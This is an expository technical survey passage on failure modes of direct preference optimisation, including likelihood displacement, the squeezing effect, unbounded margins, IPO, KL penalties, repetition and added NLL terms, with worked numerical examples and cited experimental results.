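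Real language models give every token some probability, which rules out a literal infinity. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO approaches the optimal policy if the reference model covers every answer well enough. But the error bound contains a constant at least as large as the number of possible answers, so the guarantee is of no practical use for text of any length.

### A toy model of text generation

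Rafailov and colleagues built a miniature version of text generation to see where the probability goes during training. A small recurrent network moves through a tree, choosing one of three moves at each step. The first two moves lead to one of nine end points, and the third finishes the sequence, giving 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned the network on three demonstration paths, then trained it on a single preference pair taken from those three.

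DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto paths outside the data, and the trend was similar with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. That probability gathered on a few of these paths, while the paths in the preference pair could lose much of theirs.

The DPO runs were noisy. In one, the chosen path kept much of its probability, and three repeats with the same settings divided the probability differently. Such variation is expected when a loss has many minima, because chance differences between runs can determine the outcome when the data do not. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so we can infer little from the amounts of probability about large models trained on tens of thousands of pairs.

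### Unanimous verdicts and an unlimited margin

The second weakness would remain even if the data covered every answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the Bradley–Terry formula.

If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, the formula assigns it a lead of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. The DPO loss for that pair is lowest at the same margin, because a larger one would raise the loss on the 20% of labels that disagree by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. If everyone prefers the same answer, no finite lead gives a probability of exactly one, so the loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ keeps falling as the margin $z$ grows, and the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability.

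The penalty is weakest where the preference looks most certain, and changing $\beta$ does not fix this. The shift in log-probability is the reward difference divided by $\beta$, so an infinite difference gives an infinite shift whatever the value of $\beta$.

Preferences in real datasets very often look certain. When a pair has only one verdict, the observed preference is always 100%, even if people in general would disagree about it. Even with three annotators, an answer that 80% of people prefer wins unanimously about half the time.

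Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one preference for each pair: $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $a$ over $c$. DPO moved all the probability onto $a$ at every regularisation strength they tried.

In theory RLHF has the same flaw, since its reward model would also need infinite scores to fit a unanimous verdict. In practice developers regularise reward models, which underfit the verdicts and so give finite rewards that the KL penalty can counterbalance. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting protects RLHF, and that DPO loses the protection because it has no separate reward model.

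### IPO and its fixed target

Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), one of the three losses in the over-optimisation experiments above. It starts from a more general objective, which maximises some increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that the policy's answer beats a comparison answer, minus the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi(p)$ is the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ and Bradley–Terry holds, this becomes the RLHF objective. Log-odds have no upper limit, and going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of winning raises $\Psi$ as much as going from 50% to 91%.

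IPO sets $\Psi(p) = p$, so the benefit can never exceed 1. The optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer drawn from $\mu$, the source of the dataset's answers. (The original paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$.)

To train on recorded pairs, IPO uses the gap in shifts, $h = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$. Each pair enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, the target for the gap is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. The sum $(h - 1/\beta)^2 + h^2$ is smallest halfway between the targets, and apart from constants the loss is

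$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

A gap larger than $1/(2\beta)$ raises the loss, so training reduces the gap towards that value. (The form $(z-1)^2$ in the earlier table has its target at $h = 1/\beta$, which is equivalent to halving $\beta$ in the original.) The next table shows the gap that minimises each loss for an isolated pair when $\beta = 0.1$.

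| Share of verdicts for the better answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

If a uniform reference model chooses between two answers and every comparison favours the same one, IPO gives that answer a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 51% when $\beta$ is 10, 62% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 0.1, while DPO's optimum is 100% for every $\beta$. In the experiment with three answers, IPO also stayed close to the reference model when regularisation was strong.

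These examples were tiny, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. Rafailov and colleagues then tested IPO on Pythia language models, where it reduced the drift and the decline but did not eliminate them.

One reason is that IPO does not correct for answers missing from the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a single minimum only if the policy is confined to answers that the data can contain. Their appendix gives a counterexample with three possible answers and data on only two. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, however much probability it gives the third. The toy tree experiment shows the same weakness in training.

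### The penalty in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning avoids much of this because it measures the KL divergence on answers that the policy generates during training. One policy in the first table gives 99% of its probability to the unrated answer. During PPO training, 99 of every 100 samples from this policy would be that answer, and each would incur a penalty of $\beta \log(0.99/0.333)$, or about $1.09\beta$. DPO generates no samples, so it never penalises the unrated answer.

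Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy RLHF can reach by optimising its learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of RLHF's reach. In their counterexample, the reference model is split evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, with zero probability for $y_3$, and the only preference data is one comparison that favours $y_1$ over $y_2$. The DPO loss reaches its lowest possible value whenever $y_2$ has zero probability, so a policy with 10% on $y_1$ and 90% on $y_3$ is optimal. RLHF cannot produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by some factor, which leaves $y_3$ at zero.

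The counterexample assumes unanimous preferences as well as missing coverage. Song and colleagues criticised earlier counterexamples of this kind for assuming such deterministic preferences and arbitrarily large reward errors, and designed their own proof to avoid both assumptions.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low by penalising them whenever the policy produced them.

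The penalty constrains the policy less when rewards are larger. If every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. The reference model has no penalty and a reward of at least $-R$, so a policy with a reward of at most $R$ would do worse than the reference model if its penalty exceeded $2R$. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is a log-ratio, which can grow without bound.

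Song and colleagues tested this diagnosis with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds back a KL penalty computed on answers that the policy generates during training. They trained Pythia models for one epoch on summaries of Reddit posts and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Method | KL divergence | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
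| 1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO again drifted less than DPO when the 2.8B model was trained for five epochs. This is good evidence that a penalty on the model's own samples limits drift that DPO's $\beta$ did not prevent at the setting used. It is weaker evidence that sampling is necessary, since a larger $\beta$ also reduces drift.

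Even a working KL penalty does not guarantee good text, as the decline under PPO shows. The divergence is an average, so a drastic but rare change adds little to it. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference model would produce once in two million tries, the divergence rises by only about 0.1. This is one reason to replace or supplement the KL penalty with the chi-squared penalties covered later.

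### How far the arguments apply to real networks

The null-space argument assumes the policy can assign any probabilities, as if each answer had its own setting. But a neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes those of others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that without such interactions, one gradient step leaves the probability of every answer outside the data unchanged. When they took one step on a single real preference pair, the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely.

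Some interaction between answers is unavoidable because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen answer has 10%, the rejected one 60% and an unrated one 30%, and each has its own adjustable score. If the chosen answer's score rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 1, the probabilities after renormalising are 34%, 28% and 38%. The unrated answer gains because the rejected answer started with so much more probability than the chosen one. If the chosen answer had started with 60% and the rejected one with 10%, the same score changes would have reduced the unrated answer to 15%.

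Generalisation between answers can be useful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features, with preference data on 50 of them. The best answer was among the other 50. DPO made it more likely, while the chosen answers lost probability. In a second simulation, with 500 unrelated answers and preference data on half of them, the average probability of the other half also rose, although the data contained no information about their quality. DPO therefore sometimes improves a model by moving probability to answers outside the dataset, and we cannot predict from the arguments about coverage when this will do harm.

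Shared features can also shift probability towards bad text. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a model that ignores word order and gives each word one score. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely, and "the cat sat" is chosen over "the dog sat". The two answers differ in one word, so DPO raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". If each of those scores changes by 2, the probability of the chosen sentence among all three-word strings falls from 1.6% to 0.9%, while that of "cat cat cat" rises from 1.6% to 47%. Transformers do take word order into account, so the example shows a risk of shared weights but does not predict how a transformer will behave.

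The argument about unanimous verdicts depends more on the length of training, because it describes the end point of optimisation. The experiment with three answers came close to that point. It ran for 18,000 steps with nine samples each, so the policy trained on each pair about 54,000 times. The Pythia models trained on each pair once, in roughly 720 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. Yang and colleagues also point out that a network with bounded weights never assigns a preference probability of exactly 0 or 1, so its best margin is finite, though it may be very large.

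In runs of ordinary length, $\beta$ still matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on it under all three losses. DPO ignores $\beta$ only in the limit of an infinite margin. But the damage doesn't require an infinite margin, since the decline in their runs often began long before that limit.

In practice, DPO's restraint comes largely from the training procedure. Training begins at the reference model, takes small steps and stops early, so it usually ends before the policy can reach the most distant minima. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a form of regularisation, but the same stopping point has to serve every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* notes that pairs with nearly identical answers can move towards degenerate solutions while the model is still underfitting pairs whose answers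 are more distinct. Stopping early enough to prevent this leaves the more distinct pairs only partly learned.

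## How good answers lose probability and text degrades

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose that for a short question the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.3 each, which leaves 0.4 for unrated text. The table shows two policies that training might reach with $\beta$ at 0.1.

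| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unrated text | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.489 |
| Displaced result | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.489 |

Both trained policies make the chosen answer about 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so both have a margin of $0.1 \times \log 100 = 0.46$ and the same loss. But the displaced policy produces unrated text 97% of the time.

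Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this pattern likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Under this loss, the displaced result also requires moving little probability. Starting from the last row of the table, halving the rejected answer's probability again would move only 0.00015 of the total, while doubling the chosen answer's would move 0.03, and both would widen the margin by the same amount. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected answer dominates training. That doesn't explain why the chosen answer's probability falls, because each DPO step pushes up the chosen answer's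 log-probability as hard as it pushes down the rejected one's.

The example is also unrealistic for long answers. An answer with a log-probability of −60 has a probability of about $10^{-26}$, so almost all the probability lies on unrated text before training starts. Displacement still matters because the next-token probabilities that make up the chosen answer's score also affect everything else the model writes.

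### Why both answers fall together

The two answers share one set of weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each one fastest. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, and for a small step the log-probabilities change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

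where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times DPO's weighting factor. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and it appears in both equations. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. The next table puts made-up numbers into the equations, with changes in units of $C$.

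| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The gap between the two log-probabilities widens in every row, since its change is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which can't be negative. When the gradients overlap little, the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. With more overlap, both become less likely if the rejected answer's gradient is longer, and more likely if the chosen answer's is. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer, which gives the middle row. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO lowered both log-probabilities. The last row is a risk in safety training, because an unsafe rejected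 answer can become more likely while the loss improves.

Shared wording is one source of overlap. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the chosen answer loses probability when the two answers in each pair differ by only a few tokens. Its remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when this happens. Yuan and colleagues built on this finding by working out what happens token by token when the answers differ in a single word, such as "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment".

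Tokens before the differing word have identical contexts in both answers, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel. At the differing word, training raises the probability of "positive" and lowers that of "negative", as intended. Problems arise after that word, where the same token follows two slightly different contexts.

Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative". The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the upward push after "positive" is 0.1 and the downward push after "negative" is 0.3. If the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same, the net push is −0.2, and "sentiment" becomes less likely after "positive" as well. The longer the shared ending, the more tokens lose probability this way. This reasoning holds only if the shared tokens are more probable after the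 chosen word than after the rejected one, which may not be true of every pair.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when the answers were single words, but less likely when both answers ended with the word "sentiment", and a longer shared ending lowered its probability further. Also as predicted, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in somewhat opposite directions, while those for some of the identical tokens were almost parallel.

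### Answers that the model represents alike

Shared words cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues produced severe displacement with answers one token long. They used DPO to train three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, with one prompt and one pair of words per run. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

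| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings of it |

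The fall in the last row is the largest but is harmless, since the probability went to other spellings of the same word. In the other rows, some of the lost probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

These results seem to contradict a theorem by Yuan and colleagues that a single-token chosen answer must gain probability, but their proof holds the model's hidden state fixed. The hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises the context, and the model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of this list and that token's vector. In real training the hidden state changes too, and DPO moves it in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

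A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, and only one axis matters, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" and "Never" are alike in all other respects, so the chosen vector minus the rejected one is +1, which points towards "Yes". The model starts with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never". If training moves the hidden state two units along the axis, "Yes" rises to 0.86, "No" falls to 0.13 and "Never" falls to 0.001. "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but DPO has widened the gap by making the model agree with the statement, because the subtraction cancelled most of the disagreement that the two words shared.

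For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how alike the model's representations of the two answers are, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the bracketed term in Yuan's equation for the chosen answer, but with the opposite sign, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer's probability will fall. Computing it takes only one pass of the data through the model and no training.

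To test the score, the team used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which *Smaug* had suggested as the cause, did not predict displacement. Both findings may be right, because a pair that differs by one word is a special case and most pairs in a general dataset probably differ by much more.

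Length may explain part of the score's success. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive dot products with each other, so a longer rejected answer raises the score by adding more terms. Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was often the longer one, and they used a length-normalised version of the score to filter data.

Pairs can also interfere with one another. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely, as intended. After one step on a whole dataset, many chosen answers lost probability, which they attribute partly to answers having similar meanings. Razin's one-word experiments show that displacement doesn't require many pairs, but more pairs give it more ways to arise.

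### Safety training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a more realistic setting. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and if both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

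On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO was therefore learning to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an NLL term also raised it, but by less.

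Training on the pairs of two refusals alone lowered refusal rates, and so did training on pairs in which both answers complied. The fall from compliant pairs could have a simpler cause than displacement, since training on them still pushes up the probability of a compliant answer. The fall from pairs of refusals is much harder to explain without displacement, because every chosen answer in that set was a refusal, which is the behaviour the team wanted.

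### The squeezing effect

Displacement is the chosen answer's loss of probability. To find out which outputs gain probability, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the effect of the downward push through the softmax, which turns a model's scores for candidate tokens into probabilities. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.

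Suppose a step of size $\eta$ only lowers the log-probability of a rejected token, whose probability is $p_l$. That token's score falls by $\eta(1 - p_l)$. Every other token's score rises by $\eta p_i$, where $p_i$ is its current probability, so likely tokens' scores rise more than unlikely ones'. Because the probabilities must sum to one, any token whose score rises by less than the average loses probability.

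The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ for four tokens. The three unrejected tokens start in the same proportions in both cases, and only the rejected token's initial probability differs.

| Token | Rejected token rare: before | After | Rejected token common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely alternative | 59.4% | 67.7% | 30% | 43.3% |
| Second alternative | 29.7% | 25.2% | 15% | 18.6% |
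| Third alternative | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5% | 5.6% |
| Rejected token | 1.0% | 0.2% | 50% | 32.4% |

Pushing down a common rejected token raises the probability of all three alternatives. When the rejected token is rare, it can lose less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gains more than eight, nearly all of them from the other two alternatives. If the second alternative belongs to the chosen answer, pushing down the rare token has therefore made the good answer less likely. Real steps are far smaller than this one, but the probabilities move in the same directions and the changes add up.

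Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the distribution is already peaked, as it usually is in a pretrained model. DPO also pushes up the chosen answer, so at a position where both answers have the same context, the boosts to the other tokens cancel and only the chosen and rejected tokens' scores change. After the answers diverge, their contexts differ, and the downward push can squeeze the distribution in the rejected answer's contexts.

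The squeezing effect should be worst when other models or people wrote the answers, because the policy then gives many of the rejected answers a low probability from the start. DPO's weighting factor doesn't reliably prevent squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, links it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that still get a disproportionately large downward push even though their loss is already small.

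Ren and Sutherland tested whether real models behave this way by training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many kinds of text, including the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of each and random sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO. They also summed the log-probabilities of the most probable token at each position along the chosen answer. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves only from about −130 to −90.

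This is direct evidence that the next-token distributions became more peaked. But the string of top tokens is artificial, because each token was the most likely one given the dataset's preceding text, not the preceding top tokens, so we can't tell from the sum what the model would write. Eight epochs is also much longer than the single epoch in which quality declined in Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia runs.

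If rejected answers with low probability cause the damage, raising their probability before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland tried this by including the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen answers, but after DPO it was better at each epoch count they tested.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
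|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The change also slowed the rise of the top tokens, as the theory predicts. The two judges' estimates of the benefit differ by almost 14 points after two epochs, but both rate the altered recipe higher.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for whole answers in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. They argue that when a DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen answer, most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already most likely. In their experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving the model's most likely output out of the pairs. That output became more likely during training, but the correct answers did too, so this one question does not test the case in which the chosen answer's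 probability falls.

Some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as synonyms. That paper traces the problem to downward pushes whose effects grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Keeping the terms apart is useful because displacement can happen without squeezing. In Razin's safety experiment, the models had written both answers themselves, so the rejected answers were not unusually improbable, but refusal rates still collapsed. Training on the model's own answers reduces squeezing but does not prevent displacement.

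### Repetition and failure to stop

Squeezing could plausibly lead to degenerate text. If most of the probability sits on the top token at each step, the model is less likely to move away from a bad continuation. Repetition is especially bad because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely, as *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, explains. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a paper on language models shrunk by removing weights, measured this effect by feeding a model the same sentence repeatedly. The probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly levelled off near 1.

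Preference training therefore needs to cause only the first repetition. Ren and Sutherland suggested this link but did not count repetitions in generated text. In Shi and colleagues' DPO runs, entropy rose before it fell, so squeezing can't explain the whole course of training.

Meta saw such failures when it used DPO, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, to train models of up to 405 billion parameters (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Chat models use special tokens to mark the start and end of each message, and these tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer. When Meta included them in the DPO loss, the models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta removed the special tokens from the loss for both answers, added an NLL term and discarded pairs with similar answers.

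Meta hypothesises that the loss pushes the probability of the same token both up and down, but its report gives no failure rates with and without the change. The hypothesis fits the token-by-token analysis above, which can also explain why one cause produced opposite symptoms. If the end marker has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen answer and 0.5 after the rejected one, the pushes are +0.1 and −0.5. Where the network treats the two contexts alike, the model becomes less likely to stop, or more likely if the two probabilities are reversed.

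*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a round of DPO meant to correct only the formatting of the Ling models' answers. The developers used pairs with identical reasoning and different layouts, and computed the loss only on the formatting so that training would not lower the probability of valid reasoning in the rejected answers.

The most detailed measurements come from a clinical application. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked on a Chinese-language model that plays the therapist in practice conversations for autistic children. The model was sycophantic, meaning it praised a child's wrong answer or followed the child off the subject. They built 912 preference pairs by minimally editing the therapist's reply, so the two answers in a pair often shared much of their wording. They then used these pairs to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through supervised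 fine-tuning on therapy dialogues.

The table gives results on 182 test conversations, and its last column shows the rate at which four-token sequences repeat. A reply of 30 tokens is long for this task.

| Training | Replies free of sycophancy | Mean length in tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 58.2% | 9.5 | 2.20% | 0.98% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 10.44% | 4.13% |
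| SimPO | 77.5% | 7.9 | 1.10% | 0.36% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.55% | 0.33% |

DPO greatly reduced sycophancy, but repetition quadrupled and almost five times as many replies ran long. Repetition also rose in ordinary therapy dialogues without the sycophancy traps, from 0.58% to 4.34%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed these problems.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the end-of-text token, which a model must produce to stop. They gave each model a complete reference reply and measured the probability of stopping there. It was much lower after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. When they let the models continue for 16 more tokens, the DPO model's probability of stopping stayed lower, and in more conversations it never rose above 0.3. A model that doesn't stop after a complete reply has to keep generating text, and repetition is an easy continuation.

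The paper's own method, TD-DPO, changes token weights only in the rejected answer, doubling them for tokens that differ between the two answers and halving them for shared tokens. This restored the probability of stopping to nearly its earlier level. Applying the same weights only to the chosen answer gave shared tokens half the upward push and the full downward push, and repetition rose to 5.28%. Repetition was 1.41% with the weights on both answers and 0.33% with the weights on the rejected answer only. It fell as the balance on shared tokens shifted from downward to upward, which the entanglement account predicts.

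None of these variants changed the end-of-text token alone, so the link between its probability and the repetition remains a correlation. Length could also explain the repetition. The chosen replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8, so DPO training could have favoured longer text in general. SimPO, which corrects for length, showed no rise in repetition on the same pairs, which fits the length explanation as well as any other.

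Preference training can also repair loops if it acts on few enough tokens. *Jais 3* treats the token that begins a loop as the rejected choice, and other tokens the model already considered plausible at that point as the chosen ones. An added term keeps the remaining tokens' scores close to their old values. Each training pair covers a single decision in one context, so there is no shared ending whose probability training could lower.

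### When a falling probability is harmless

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not by itself a sign of damage. Rafailov and colleagues expected some fall. In their experiments and in those of Shi and colleagues, the best text came with moderate falls.

A large fall in an answer's probability can also be misleading, because it may reflect only a small change per token. If a 300-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the average token in it has lost less than 1% of its probability. The model may just have shifted probability to slightly different wording, as when Llama-3-8B switched from "Yes" to "yes". Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many models there. They infer this from the good results, as nobody traced where the probability went in those models.

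Whether a fall in the chosen answer's probability is harmful depends partly on how good that answer is. Yuan and colleagues distinguish data in which the chosen answers are ideal, such as human demonstrations or the output of a much stronger model, from pairs written by the model being trained. In the second kind, the chosen answer may be only the better of two mediocre attempts, and the model can improve by shifting probability to better answers. Lowering the probability of a correct proof or a working program is more likely to do harm, because most small changes to either introduce errors.

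It also depends on the likely alternatives to the chosen answer. An open-ended request for travel advice has many good replies, so probability that leaves the chosen one has a fair chance of moving to another good one. For an unsafe request, the main alternative to refusing is complying. The experiments above suggest being especially careful when the model represents the two answers in a pair almost identically, or when the rejected answer was already very unlikely. A developer can check for both before training, using the CHES score for the first and the reference model's log-probabilities for the second.

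The chosen answer's log-probability falls during training in both harmless and harmful cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Razin and colleagues concede that their theory doesn't predict in general which kinds of answer will gain probability. Tests of generated text should therefore cover refusal rates, repetition and the share of replies that stop where they should, as well as win rates.

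## Constraint terms added to DPO and what they cost

Two policies in the worked example near the start had the same DPO loss of 0.371. The first raised the chosen answer's log-probability from −60 to −58 and lowered the rejected answer's from −55 to −61. The second lowered both, to −64 for the chosen answer and −67 for the rejected one.

Researchers have added terms to DPO that try to prevent the second outcome by keeping the chosen answer's probability from falling or by penalising distance from the reference model more heavily. Other terms correct for length.

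### Holding up the chosen answer

The most direct addition is an NLL term, which keeps doing supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer while DPO runs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. If the answers in the example have 50 tokens and $\alpha$ is 1, the term adds 1.16 to the first policy's loss and 1.28 to the second's, so training now favours the first.

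Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested the term on reasoning problems in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not, giving 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They did much the same with ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows test accuracy after one round of training.

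| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an NLL term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K the NLL term added 11 points to DPO, and on MATH DPO brought no improvement without it. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before DPO was no substitute, since their log-probability then fell even faster during DPO, whereas with the NLL term it rose. Training against the rejected solutions also mattered. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions alone raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, presumably because the two share so much text.

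These tasks suit the method unusually well because each question has one right answer, so imitating a correct solution is rarely a mistake, and because the model had written nearly all the solutions itself. Pang and colleagues say they do not know whether the term would help with open-ended instructions, or whether it is needed when other models wrote the answers.

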